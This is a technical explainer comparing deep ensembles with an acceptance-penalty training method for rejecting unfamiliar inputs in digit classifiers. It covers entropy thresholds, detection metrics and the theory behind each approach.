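# Rejecting unfamiliar inputs: neural network ensembles compared with penalties on acceptance

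## The problem, the two approaches and the test images

Out-of-distribution detection is the branch of machine learning that deals with inputs from sources not covered by a model's training data. A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes and has no built-in way to detect such inputs. It assigns a class to every input, often with high confidence. Much of the research uses handwritten digits because the images are tiny and anyone can see when an answer is clearly wrong.

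A neural network trained to read only the digits 0 to 8 may well read a 9 as a 4 or a 7, which is an understandable mistake. But it also labels images of a shoe or random grey dots as digits. Feng, Sondhi and colleagues (2019) used this setup to compare two remedies in *Selective prediction-set models with coverage guarantees*.

The problem comes from the softmax, the last step of the network's calculation. The network computes a raw score for each of the nine classes, takes the exponential of each score, and divides each exponential by the total of all nine. The results are positive and sum to one for any image. Because there is no class for "none of these", all the probability goes to digits. The nine numbers are in effect probabilities that assume the image shows one of the digits 0 to 8, and the network computes them even for a shoe, where that assumption is false.

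Given a shoe, the network usually assigns one of the nine classes more than an equal share of 11%, because taking exponentials of the raw scores magnifies the gaps between them. If eight of the raw scores are equal and the ninth is higher by 3, the ninth class gets 72% of the probability. If the gap is 5, it gets 95%. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network that had learned all ten digits, and the top class received 91% on average.

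### Abstaining, and two reasons for it

A model accepts an input when it gives a prediction and abstains when it declines to give one. The case for abstaining is clearest in a hospital. *Selective prediction-set models with coverage rate guarantees*, the revision of the Feng paper published in *Biometrics* in 2023, describes an algorithm that handles the easy patients and leaves the difficult ones to a clinician. A model's acceptance probability for a kind of input is the share of those inputs that it accepts. If it names a digit for 16 out of 100 images of shoes, its acceptance probability for shoes is 16%.

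A model can have two different reasons to abstain. One is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from variation in the outcome itself. For example, a smudged digit could equally be a 3 or an 8, and no amount of training data would settle it, because people who wrote that same smudge would have meant 3 half the time and 8 the other half. The other is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. The shoe is an example of this, and adding labelled shoes to the training data reduces the uncertainty.

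Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, built a test collection around nearly this pair of examples. They used ambiguous digits for the first kind of uncertainty and pictures of clothing for the second. According to *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), they made the ambiguous digits by compressing two digits into short numerical codes, picking a point between the codes, and expanding that point into an image. Borras, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Preserving QBNNs*, call the collection the main community standard for testing whether Bayesian neural networks, which put probability distributions on their weights, can distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty.

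Mukhoti and colleagues add that aleatoric uncertainty has no meaning for a shoe, since there is no true proportion of 3s among shoes for a network to get right or wrong.

### Measuring uncertainty with entropy

Both remedies rely on predictive entropy, a measure of how widely the predicted probabilities spread over the classes. With *p* standing for the probability of each class in turn, and natural logarithms:

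H = −Σ *p* ln *p*

Entropy is zero when one class gets everything. With nine classes it peaks at ln 9, about 2.20, when all nine get equal shares.

In an intermediate case, one digit gets 95% and the other eight split the remaining 5% evenly, at 0.625% each. The leading digit contributes 0.95 × 0.051, or about 0.05, and the other eight together contribute 0.05 × 5.08, or about 0.25. The total entropy is about 0.30. Feng and colleagues chose this case to set their entropy threshold, so the model abstains whenever entropy exceeds 0.3.

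The smudge with a 50–50 split has an entropy of 0.69, so the rule rejects it. If the network gives a shoe 97% for a single digit and spreads the rest evenly, the entropy is only 0.20 and the rule accepts it. The rule therefore rejects shoes only if the network spreads its probabilities on them, which ordinary training does not make it do. Mukhoti and colleagues found that networks with the same training data can give the same unfamiliar image low entropy, high entropy or anything in between.

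### Two remedies

A deep ensemble uses that inconsistency. The practitioner trains several networks separately from different random starting weights, without changing the training procedure, then averages their predicted probabilities and applies the entropy threshold to the average. If one network gives the shoe a 97% probability of being a 1 and another gives it a 97% probability of being a 7, either network alone would accept the shoe. Their average has an entropy of about 0.85, well over the threshold, so the ensemble rejects it.

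The other remedy changes the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. Feng and colleagues add a term called the uniform acceptance penalty, which raises the loss when the network accepts inputs anywhere in the space of possible inputs and weights every region of that space equally. Around real digits, accepting can still give a lower total loss if the predictions are good, because the loss also rises by a fixed amount for each training image the network declines. In regions with no training data, nothing offsets the penalty, so abstaining gives the lowest loss. The method doesn't need examples of unfamiliar inputs, such as pictures of shoes, because the training procedure estimates the penalty from random points in the space. A model trained this way is a penalised selective model; the 2019 preprint abbreviates the method as ULM and the revision as pSPS.

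The two approaches can be combined in an ensemble of penalised networks. Feng and colleagues tested an ensemble of five penalised networks, an ensemble of five ordinary networks, and single networks of each kind.

### The images

The familiar images nearly always come from MNIST, a set of 70,000 grayscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 pixels square, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The digits come from forms that census employees and high-school students filled in for NIST, the US standards institute. Cohen, Afshar and colleagues (2017) note in *EMNIST* that several groups have passed 99.7% accuracy on MNIST, a level at which the labels themselves may be in doubt.

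The unfamiliar images come from several places. Near ones resemble the training data, and far ones do not:

| Image set | What it contains | Compared with handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen digit | MNIST 9s, for a network that learned only 0 to 8 | Near |
| EMNIST letters | Handwritten letters from the same NIST collection, in 26 classes that merge capitals and small letters | Near |
| NotMNIST | The letters A to J in computer typefaces | Near |
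| Fashion-MNIST | 70,000 product pictures in ten classes, among them sandals, sneakers and ankle boots | Far |
| Grayscale CIFAR-10 | Photographs of animals and vehicles, without their colour | Far |
| Noise | Pixels with random values | Far |

Some of these sets need preparation before a network trained on digits can process them. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* provides 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, so Hendrycks and Gimpel removed the colour and rescaled them. Fashion-MNIST needs no preparation, because Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017, *Fashion-MNIST*) took photographs from the website of the retailer Zalando, shrank them to MNIST's size and inverted the brightness, so that each garment appears light on a dark background, as the digits do.

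That last step is one reason researchers disagree about what counts as near. In *OpenOOD*, a benchmark that covers dozens of detection methods, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) class both NotMNIST and Fashion-MNIST as near to MNIST because the background style is similar, and they class photographs and textures as far. They distinguish datasets where only the classes have changed from those where the visual style has changed as well. The table groups datasets by what the pictures show, so it treats Fashion-MNIST's clothing as far from MNIST's digits. Both groupings are defensible, but "near" scores from different papers may not be comparable.

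Near inputs are usually expected to be harder to catch than far ones. *COOkeD* (2025) explains that a far input differs in style as well as in class, which gives a detector more evidence. This tendency has exceptions. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, *AOE* (2026) reports that a simple detector did slightly worse on the far images than on the near ones.

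A handwritten O can be identical to a zero, and a plain vertical stroke may be an I or a 1. A network that accepts such a letter has arguably made no mistake, so for EMNIST letters an acceptance probability of zero is not a sensible target.

### Scoring a detector

Suppose a network sees ten images, five familiar digits and five unfamiliar pictures, and their entropies are:

- familiar: 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.25, 0.60
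- unfamiliar: 0.20, 0.45, 0.90, 1.20, 1.60

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) equals the chance that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one. Five familiar and five unfamiliar images make 25 pairs. The unfamiliar image at 0.20 scores higher than three of the familiar ones, the one at 0.45 scores higher than four, and the other three score higher than all five. The unfamiliar image therefore scores higher in 22 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 88%, compared with 50% for guessing.

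FPR@95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the model accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones, so a lower value is better. The test has only five familiar images, and accepting four would reach only 80%, so the threshold must accept all five, which puts it at 0.60. Two of the five unfamiliar images score below 0.60 and are accepted, so FPR@95 is 40%.

An acceptance probability needs a threshold too, and the choice of threshold changes it a great deal:

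| Accept if entropy is at most | Familiar images accepted | Unfamiliar images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 0.30 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 0.60 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The network is the same in every row. The first row looks better in the last column only because the network there rejects two in five good digits. A model that abstained on everything would accept no shoes, but it would be useless. An acceptance probability on unfamiliar images therefore means very little without the acceptance rate on familiar images. Feng and colleagues give both, and their models all accept between 87% and 90% of the digits they were trained to read, so the other columns are roughly comparable.

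AUROC and FPR@95 avoid this problem, but they treat every familiar image as one the model should accept, even when abstaining is right. Suppose the familiar image at 0.60 is the smudge that could be a 3 or an 8. Removing it raises AUROC from 88% to 95% and lowers FPR@95 from 40% to 20%, although the network handles shoes exactly as before. This happens because the score mixes the two kinds of uncertainty. Mukhoti and colleagues warn that standard test sets often hide this weakness because they contain so few ambiguous images.

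### The 2016 baseline

Comparisons usually start with the method that Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed in 2016, which Yang and colleagues call the first and most basic baseline. It takes the largest probability predicted by one ordinary network and treats a low value as a warning that the input is unfamiliar. The method can be useful even though noise scores 91% on average, because familiar digits tend to score higher still and detection depends only on the difference.

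Their digit network reached an AUROC of 99% against noise with evenly distributed pixel values, 96% against handwritten characters from Omniglot, 95% against grayscale CIFAR-10, 90% against noise drawn from a bell curve, and 85% against NotMNIST. Images that looked less like digits were not always easier to detect. The network detected the Omniglot characters, which look a good deal like digits, better than the bell-curve noise.

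Researchers still use the method as a baseline. In *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), it averages an AUROC of 82% over five sets of unfamiliar photographs. Its average FPR@95 is 57%, which means that a threshold that accepts 95% of the familiar pictures also accepts more than half of the unfamiliar ones.

The baseline is also closely related to the entropy threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel tried scoring images by how far the predicted probabilities were from uniform, which equals the maximum possible entropy minus the actual entropy. The results were close to those from scoring by the largest probability. A single network with an entropy threshold, the simplest competitor in the Feng experiment, is therefore roughly the 2016 method.

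## What averaging networks can reveal about unfamiliar inputs

An ensemble of digit classifiers can reject an image of a shoe that each member would accept on its own, but only if the members give different answers to it. Any such differences are a by-product of ordinary training, because all the members learn from the same digits and the loss depends only on their answers to digits.

### The deep ensemble recipe

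Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed the method as a simpler alternative to Bayesian neural networks. The recipe has four steps:

1. Choose a training loss that is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones.
2. Give each network its own random starting weights. Five networks is the default.
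3. Train each network separately on the whole training set, shuffling the images in a different random order each time.
4. Average the networks' predicted probabilities, with equal weights.

The usual loss for classifiers, minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, already meets the condition in step 1. For the smudge that is a 3 half the time and an 8 the other half, the loss averages 0.69 if the network predicts 50–50 and 1.20 if it predicts 90–10. Training therefore favours accurate probabilities, but only for the kinds of input in the training data.

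The paper also describes an optional step that adds an altered copy of each training image. The copy keeps the original label, but each pixel is shifted by 1% of its range in the direction that raises the loss. This makes the predictions smoother around the training images.

Older ensemble methods often give each member a different random sample of the data, drawn with replacement. Each sample contains only about 63% of the distinct images, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that sampling this way made their ensembles worse. Neural networks trained on the same data still end up different, because the training loss has many local minima and different starting weights lead to different minima. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues base their case for the method on experiments, and they concede that it is not obvious when and why an ensemble of networks should give good uncertainty estimates.

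### Splitting the entropy of the average

The entropy of an ensemble's averaged prediction has two parts:

entropy of the average = average entropy of the members + ensemble disagreement

Disagreement is never negative, because averaging several sets of probabilities can only spread them out. It is also called mutual information, since it equals the amount that knowing which member made a prediction would reveal about the predicted class. Here is the split for five networks and nine classes:

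| Predictions of the five members | Entropy of the average | Average member entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All give 97% to the 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Three give 97% to the 1, two give 97% to the 7 | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| All split 50–50 between 3 and 8 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| All spread evenly over nine classes | 2.20 | 2.20 | 0 |

An entropy threshold of 0.3 accepts only the top row, where the networks confidently agree. A threshold on disagreement would reject only the second row. That is an advantage for the smudge, which is a familiar kind of image, but a drawback if all five networks spread their probabilities evenly on a shoe. The shoe would then be accepted because the disagreement is zero, even though every network is unsure.

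Researchers usually read the average member entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and the disagreement between members as epistemic uncertainty. If so, an ensemble should detect unfamiliar inputs. *An out-of-distribution discriminator based on Bayesian neural network epistemic uncertainty* (2022) argues that epistemic uncertainty about an image falls as the training set gains similar images, so it should be roughly inversely proportional to the density of training data around that image. The tutorial *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) says model uncertainty should be the "premier method" for detection. This expectation is common enough that detecting unfamiliar inputs has become a standard test for measures of epistemic uncertainty, according to *probly* (2026).

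In theory, averaging networks may fail to reveal unfamiliar inputs, because networks can be extremely confident far from their training data and their disagreement need not follow the density of that data.

### Confidence far from the training data

Most image classifiers are ReLU networks, which set negative intermediate values to zero and leave positive ones unchanged. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, for almost any input, multiplying every value by a growing factor α makes the probability of one class approach 1. The theorem also covers networks with convolutions, pooling and skip connections.

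The proof has three steps.

A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, the same units output zero for every input, and the rest of the network only multiplies by weights and adds constants. Each class score in that region is therefore a linear function of the pixels plus a constant.

Second, each region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Increasing α moves the input along a straight line away from the origin, so the input cannot leave a region and return to it later. Because the number of regions is finite, the input eventually stays in one of them.

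Third, in that last region every class score changes at a constant rate as α grows, so the lead of the class with the highest rate eventually grows without limit. For example, if that class leads eight other classes with equal scores by 0.5α, its lead at α = 20 is 10, which gives it 99.96% of the probability.

The theorem requires that no two class scores depend on the pixels in exactly the same way within a region. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak for a normally trained network. The word "almost" excludes the rare directions in which two classes tie for the highest rate.

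This behaviour comes from the architecture. The same paper proves the opposite for radial basis function networks, whose class scores are sums of terms that shrink with distance from the training points. Far from all of these points, every score is close to zero, so the class probabilities are nearly equal.

The theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and so images cannot be scaled up indefinitely. Hein and colleagues tested how much protection this limit gives by scaling up random noise until a network reached 99.9% confidence. For a network trained on MNIST, the median scaling factor needed was only 1.5. When they moved the enlarged images back into the permitted range, the network still had more than 95% confidence on 98.7% of them. The same network was less confident on ordinary unfamiliar images, with a top probability that averaged 65% on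 Fashion-MNIST.

### Five saturated networks and a threshold

The theorem is about a single network. The conclusion for an ensemble with an entropy threshold is derived from that theorem and is not a published result.

Suppose an input lies so far out that each of five networks gives essentially 100% to one class. Each member's own entropy is then zero, so the entropy of the average consists entirely of disagreement. If all five choose the same class, the entropy is 0 and the ensemble accepts the input. If they split 4 to 1, the average is 80% and 20%, and the entropy is

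−0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2 = 0.50

which is above 0.3, so the ensemble rejects the input. A 3 to 2 split gives 0.67, and five different answers give 1.61. A single dissenting network is enough, and this remains true for ensembles of up to eleven members. With twelve, one dissenter raises the entropy only to 0.29.

A five-member ensemble therefore rejects an input far from the training data unless all its members make the same mistake. The chance of a shared mistake depends on the training procedure. Because the members train separately, their answers to a given image are independent draws from the answers the procedure could produce. If those answers were spread evenly over nine digits, all five members would agree about once in 6,600 cases. If 90% of the networks the procedure could produce called the shoe a 1, all five members would call it a 1 59% of the time.

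Adding members doesn't always help. As an ensemble grows very large, the split among its members approaches the split in the whole population of possible networks, and the threshold of 0.3 rejects the image if more than about 9% of that population disagrees with the majority. With 10% dissenting, a very large ensemble always rejects the shoe, while five networks accept it 59% of the time. With 5% dissenting, the very large ensemble always accepts it, while five networks accept it 77% of the time. Some methods therefore train members to disagree.

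In *Know Your Limits* (2021), Ulmer and Cinà proved a related theorem about ensembles. They increase one feature of the input, such as a measurement in a patient's record, and hold the others fixed. They assume that, in the region where the input ends up, every class score of every ensemble member responds to every feature. Four uncertainty scores then approach fixed values as the feature grows: the largest averaged probability, the variance of the class probabilities across members, predictive entropy and ensemble disagreement.

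Ulmer and Cinà conclude that these scores cannot reliably detect unfamiliar inputs, but their theorem supports a weaker claim. Detection fails only where the fixed value is low, and it can be high. If five networks settle into a 4 to 1 split, for example, the entropy stays at 0.50 and the threshold rejects every input further out. Ulmer and Cinà recognise that the level seems to depend on how much the members disagree, but they leave the exact relationship open. In their experiments on two-dimensional artificial data, an ordinary ensemble had large open-ended areas of constant uncertainty. These areas were less apparent in an ensemble whose training encourages its members to differ.

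The result is still a reason for caution. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) cites it when explaining that its own detection experiments do not show that uncertainty scores are reliable in general.

### Whether uncertainty answers the right question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, make the more basic objection that an ensemble's uncertainty is about which familiar label to assign, whereas detection requires knowing whether the input came from a different source. In one of their examples, a small network trained to tell cars from trucks labelled pictures of dogs as trucks, with about the same confidence as for real trucks. Its training had not required it to learn features that separate trucks from dogs.

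Measuring epistemic uncertainty does not solve this, they argue. In a Bayesian model, the posterior is the probability distribution over the network's weights given the training data. As the amount of familiar data grows without limit, the posterior narrows to a point and epistemic uncertainty disappears. If epistemic uncertainty measured unfamiliarity, no input would then be unfamiliar. But a shoe is still unfamiliar to a network trained only on digits, however many digits it was trained on, so epistemic uncertainty and unfamiliarity must be different quantities.

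A shoe certainly remains unfamiliar, and the uncertainty is about labels, because the entropy formula contains only class probabilities. The argument's weak point is the claim that epistemic uncertainty disappears for every input, including unfamiliar ones.

Jain and Bates (2025) proved in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* that, for any test input, the mutual information between the label and a model's weights shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of training examples. The proof assumes that some setting of the weights gives exactly the true probabilities and that the data can single out this setting. They acknowledge that both assumptions look doubtful for neural networks.

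Fitting a curve to points shows why the assumptions matter. Enough points in one place determine a straight line everywhere, but they determine a curve that can bend freely only where the points lie. *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (2021) describes both situations. Its example of a flexible model is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, with a radial basis function kernel, which makes a function's values at distant points nearly independent. Training data reduces this model's uncertainty only nearby, so it would remain uncertain about shoes however many digits it was trained on.

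Li and colleagues show uncertainty disappearing in an experiment similar to the straight-line example. They took a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, kept its features fixed, and trained only a final linear layer to recognise airplanes, dogs and trucks. They approximated the posterior over that layer's weights with a bell curve. As the training data increased, the posterior narrowed and detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse, until it was close to that of a single network. This is expected with fixed features and a linear layer. The experiment does not show that the same thing happens in a deep ensemble, where every layer starts from different random weights.

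The flexible-model reply is also limited, because real networks may not behave like the Gaussian process in the example. In *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, D'Angelo and Henning (2021) studied infinitely wide networks, for which exact Bayesian calculation is possible. They found that common architectures lead to uncertainties that do not reflect where the training data lies. Flexibility therefore makes uncertainty about shoes possible but doesn't guarantee it.

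The best reply to Li and colleagues is the more modest one that a score can rank shoes above digits without measuring unfamiliarity, and that real training sets are finite. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) takes roughly this position. It acknowledges the critique that such scores address the wrong question, but reports that mutual information separated unfamiliar images from CIFAR-10 better than two other measures of epistemic uncertainty did. Li and colleagues' argument therefore rules out a general guarantee but leaves open how well ensembles work on particular data.

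### What the disagreement estimates

Ensemble disagreement can also be interpreted without Bayesian posteriors. A frequentist asks how much a prediction would change if someone drew a new sample of training data and trained again with a new random seed, which sets the starting weights and the shuffling. A deep ensemble varies only the seed, since all its members learn from the same data.

Jain and Bates measured how much networks vary because of the random seed and how much because of the training data. To imitate a new sample of data, they gave the existing training examples random weights, a form of the statistical bootstrap. For CIFAR-10, they made 25 reweighted training sets and trained 25 networks on each, plus another 25 on the original data, for a total of 650 networks. They measured the seed's effect by comparing networks trained on the same set, and the data's effect by comparing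 the average for each set.

| Task | Training examples | Data part relative to seed part | Deep ensemble's disagreement relative to seed part |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50,000 | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| ImageNet photographs | 1.28 million | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| AG News articles, by topic | 120,000 | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| ISIC skin lesions, benign or malignant | 900 | 0.66 | 0.84 |

The figures are slopes of lines fitted across test examples. In every task, the seed caused more variation than the data, and the ensemble's disagreement was close to the variation due to the seed. These two measures also ranked the test examples in nearly the same order, with rank correlations between 0.94 and 0.97. This helps explain why deep ensembles work as well as they do, since they leave out only the smaller source of variation, the data. Leaving it out matters most for the skin lesions, where the training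 set is tiny.

For two classes, their theorem gives a simple approximation when the training set is large:

disagreement ≈ variance of *p* / (2*p*(1 − *p*))

Here *p* is the true probability of one class, and the variance is the variance of the model's estimate of *p*. If the estimate typically varies by 0.05, the disagreement is 0.005 when *p* is 0.5 and 0.026 when *p* is 0.95. The same variation produces about five times as much disagreement when the true answer is nearly certain, and this is where more data can remove the most uncertainty.

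None of this automatically applies to shoes. Reweighting a set of digits produces another set of digits, so even the full bootstrap does not imitate data that would teach a network about footwear. Both parts describe how much predictions vary among networks trained on the same source of digits, which for a shoe may be a lot or very little.

### Larger ensembles and wider networks

Disagreement also depends on whether the members being compared are single networks or ensembles. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2025) considers the case where each member is itself an ensemble. Suppose half of all possible networks classify a shoe as a 1 and the other half classify it as a 7. Two single networks will often disagree completely, but two ensembles of a hundred networks each will both predict close to 50–50 and barely disagree. As the ensembles grow, their averages approach the same limit,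 so the disagreement between them goes to zero. Kirsch calls this epistemic uncertainty collapse.

The uncertainty remains, but it is now mostly within the ensembles. The disagreement among all the individual networks equals the disagreement between the ensembles plus the average disagreement within them, so as the first part shrinks, the second makes up a larger share of the total. Someone who looks only at the ensembles' outputs sees the same pattern as with the smudge, where all members are unsure in the same way.

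To test this, Kirsch grouped 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into ensembles of increasing size, from 24 single networks to two ensembles of twelve. The unfamiliar images were photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. As the groups grew, disagreement between the groups on the house numbers fell towards zero. AUROC based on that disagreement also fell, although it stayed at roughly 97% to 98%. Kirsch notes that a drop of this size is still enough to separate the best methods from the baselines. Disagreement also collapses in ensembles of random forests, which consist of decision trees, so the effect is not limited to neural networks.

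Regrouping the 24 networks doesn't change their overall average or its entropy, so it doesn't affect a threshold on that entropy.

Kirsch also suggests that a single wide network may behave like an ensemble internally, because it averages over many units. He trained ensembles of ten small networks on MNIST and then widened the networks by factors of up to 128:

| | Original width | 128 times wider |
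|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on digits | 98.0% | 98.5% |
| Mean disagreement on digits | 0.040 | 0.010 |
| Mean disagreement on Fashion-MNIST | 0.228 | 0.110 |
| AUROC from disagreement | 82.4% | 84.8% |
| AUROC from entropy | 83.3% | 85.1% |

Disagreement on clothing fell by half, yet detection improved slightly, probably because disagreement on digits fell by about three-quarters and AUROC depends only on how the images rank. Kirsch says the results fit his explanation but do not prove it, since something else could cause the decline in wide networks.

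As the networks widened, the gap between the mean entropy on clothing and on digits narrowed from 0.48 to 0.28. This change affects a fixed threshold more than it affects AUROC. A cutoff chosen in advance, such as 0.3, could accept more clothing with the wider networks even though they rank the images better.

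## What a penalty on acceptance teaches a network

A deep ensemble trains each network as usual, so its members never learn when to abstain. The uniform acceptance penalty changes the training and builds on an older idea, the reject option, in which a classifier incurs a fixed loss each time it declines to answer.

### The reject option

*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the idea to work by C. K. Chow in 1957. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the optimal rule for rejecting inputs and the general relation between a system's error rate and its rejection rate.

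Yuan and Wegkamp (2010) assign a loss of 1 to a wrong answer, *d* to abstaining, and 0 to a right answer. If the most probable class has probability *t*, answering has an expected loss of 1 − *t*, so abstaining is better whenever *t* is below 1 − *d*. With *d* = 0.2, the classifier should abstain whenever its most probable class has a probability below 80%.

This rule needs the true class probabilities, which are unknown in practice. Bartlett and Wegkamp (2008), in *Classification with a Reject Option using a Hinge Loss*, studied how to learn a rejecting classifier from two-class data. Minimising the average cost over the training examples is hard because the cost jumps between 0, *d* and 1. A small change to the classifier usually leaves the cost the same, so it doesn't show which direction would reduce the cost. They replaced this cost with a convex loss, which has no poor local minima.

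Chow's rule handles the smudge through what *Classification with Reject Option* calls ambiguity rejection. Rejecting the shoe requires novelty rejection, which the rule does not provide because a network can be as confident about a shoe as about a digit.

### The penalised objective

Feng and colleagues keep the price for abstaining and add a charge for accepting. Let *a*(*x*) be 1 if the model accepts input *x* and 0 if it abstains. Training minimises

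average of [ *a*(*x*) · loss + (1 − *a*(*x*)) · δ ] + λ ∫ *a*(*x*) d*x*

The average is over the training images, and the integral is over the whole input space. The objective has three parts:

- **Prediction loss.** When the model accepts a training image, it pays the usual loss, minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct digit.
- **Cost of abstaining.** When the model declines a training image, it pays δ, whatever the image shows.
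- **Uniform acceptance penalty.** The model pays λ for each unit of volume in which it accepts, whether or not any training image lies there.

In the digit experiment, δ is 0.3. If a network assigns the correct digit a probability of 97%, its loss is 0.03, so accepting the image is better than abstaining by 0.27. If it assigns the correct digit only 60%, its loss is 0.51, which is more than δ, so it would do better to abstain.

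The lowest expected loss achievable on an input is the entropy of its true label probabilities, so δ is also an entropy threshold. Feng and colleagues also give a version for numerical outcomes, in which the model predicts an interval and the loss depends on the interval's width and how far the outcome falls outside it.

The penalty weights all regions equally by design. *Selective prediction-set models with coverage rate guarantees* also considers weighting regions by how common their inputs are. The penalty would then be highest for accepting ordinary digits and zero for accepting inputs that never occur in the training source, which is the opposite of what the method needs.

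Under this objective, a model that abstains on half of the training images learns to predict from only the other half. To address this weakness, the revision includes another term, the information borrowing penalty, which is the ordinary loss averaged over all training images and multiplied by a constant γ. The preprint used the same term without naming it and set γ to 0.5.

### The ideal rule

With unlimited data and a completely flexible model, the objective leads to an exact rule for when to accept. Let *p*(*x*) be the density of the training source at *x*, and *L*(*x*) the lowest expected loss that any prediction can achieve there. The average over training images becomes an integral weighted by *p*(*x*), and the objective becomes

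δ + ∫ [ (*L*(*x*) − δ) · *p*(*x*) + λ ] · *a*(*x*) d*x*

The decision at one input does not affect the contribution of any other, so it is possible to minimise the integral point by point. Accepting *x* lowers the total only if the bracket is negative. Dividing the bracket by *p*(*x*) gives the rule:

accept *x* only if *L*(*x*) + λ/*p*(*x*) < δ

Where the density is zero, the bracket equals λ, which is positive, so the model abstains. The information borrowing term does not change the rule, because it does not depend on *a*(*x*) and the same predictions minimise it.

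Here is the rule with δ = 0.3 and λ = 0.01:

| Expected loss | Density | λ/density | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.06 | Accept |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.55 | Abstain |
| 0.40 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.41 | Abstain |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 | Accept |
| 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.35 | Abstain |

The second input is easy but very rare, and the third is common but ambiguous. The last two are equally rare, and the model accepts only the easier one.

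An outlier detector would treat those last two inputs alike, because it measures only how unusual an input is, regardless of the prediction task. With a density cutoff of 0.1, it would reject both and accept the ambiguous third input. Adding an entropy threshold would reject the third input too, but no density cutoff separates the last two. Under the penalised rule, the minimum density for acceptance rises with the expected loss, from 0.033 for no loss to 0.1 for a loss of 0.2 and 1 for a loss of 0.29.

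The revision presents this as the method's advantage over a separate detector, since the model can keep rare inputs that it predicts well. The advantage depends on knowing the loss *L*(*x*) for rare inputs. The ideal rule assumes *L*(*x*) is known, but a real network has to estimate it from the few rare examples it has seen, and its estimates are least reliable for such inputs.

### Drawing points from the input space

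Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a neural network, so each training step draws points uniformly at random from the input space and averages the network's acceptance over them. This average times the volume of the space is an unbiased estimate of the integral. The networks in the revised paper train in a couple of minutes, only slightly longer than ordinary ones.

The method therefore depends on what counts as the input space. If the space for digits is every possible image of 28 by 28 pixels, which is the obvious choice, almost every random draw from it looks like television static. The network would learn to reject static, and the penalty would have almost no effect on its decisions closer to the digits.

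Feng and colleagues shrink the space with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the training images vary most. They describe each image by its scores on the top 300 components, which capture over 99% of the variation among the digits. In the preprint, they also whiten the scores, rescaling each one to have the same variance. In the revision, they define the input space as the smallest box that contains all the training images' scores.

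For convolutional networks, which need an image as input, the procedure draws a point from the same box and converts it back into pixels. These images don't look like handwritten digits, but according to the revision, they are good enough for teaching the network to abstain.

Even this smaller box is mostly empty. If each whitened score has a standard deviation of 1 and the box extends four standard deviations in each direction, a typical digit lies about √300, or 17, from the centre of the box, and a typical random draw lies at √(300 × 16/3), or 40. With 300 scores, random draws vary so little in distance that practically none are as close to the centre as a typical digit. The network is trained on digits and distant random points, so how it treats anything in between depends on how it generalises, whereas the ideal rule uses the exact density at every point.

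### How the penalty raises entropy

A model could have a separate output for deciding whether to accept. Feng and colleagues instead tie acceptance to the entropy of the predicted probabilities. The preprint gives the formula

*a*(*x*) = sigmoid( β · (*H*(*x*) − δ) )

where *H*(*x*) is the predicted entropy, β is a positive number, and the sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. As printed, the formula accepts the wrong inputs. With β = 20, an entropy of 0.05 gives an acceptance probability of 0.7%, and an entropy of 0.55 gives 99.3%. The ideal rule in the same paper requires the reverse, and the trained networks accept nearly 90% of familiar digits, so the sign is almost certainly a misprint. Replacing *H*(*x*) − δ with δ − *H*(*x*) corrects it.

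With the corrected formula, the network can reduce the penalty at a random point only by raising its predicted entropy there, so the penalty in effect trains the network to be uncertain at those points. This is similar to methods that train for low confidence on noise or on collections of outlier images. One difference is that the sigmoid flattens out once entropy is well above 0.3, so the penalty stops raising entropy long before the probabilities are equal.

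Tying acceptance to entropy also means the network must sometimes output inaccurate probabilities. The ideal rule rejects the second input in the table, even though its expected loss is only 0.05. To reject it, the network has to output probabilities with an entropy above 0.3, although the label is nearly certain. The information borrowing term discourages this because it penalizes poor probabilities even on rejected inputs.

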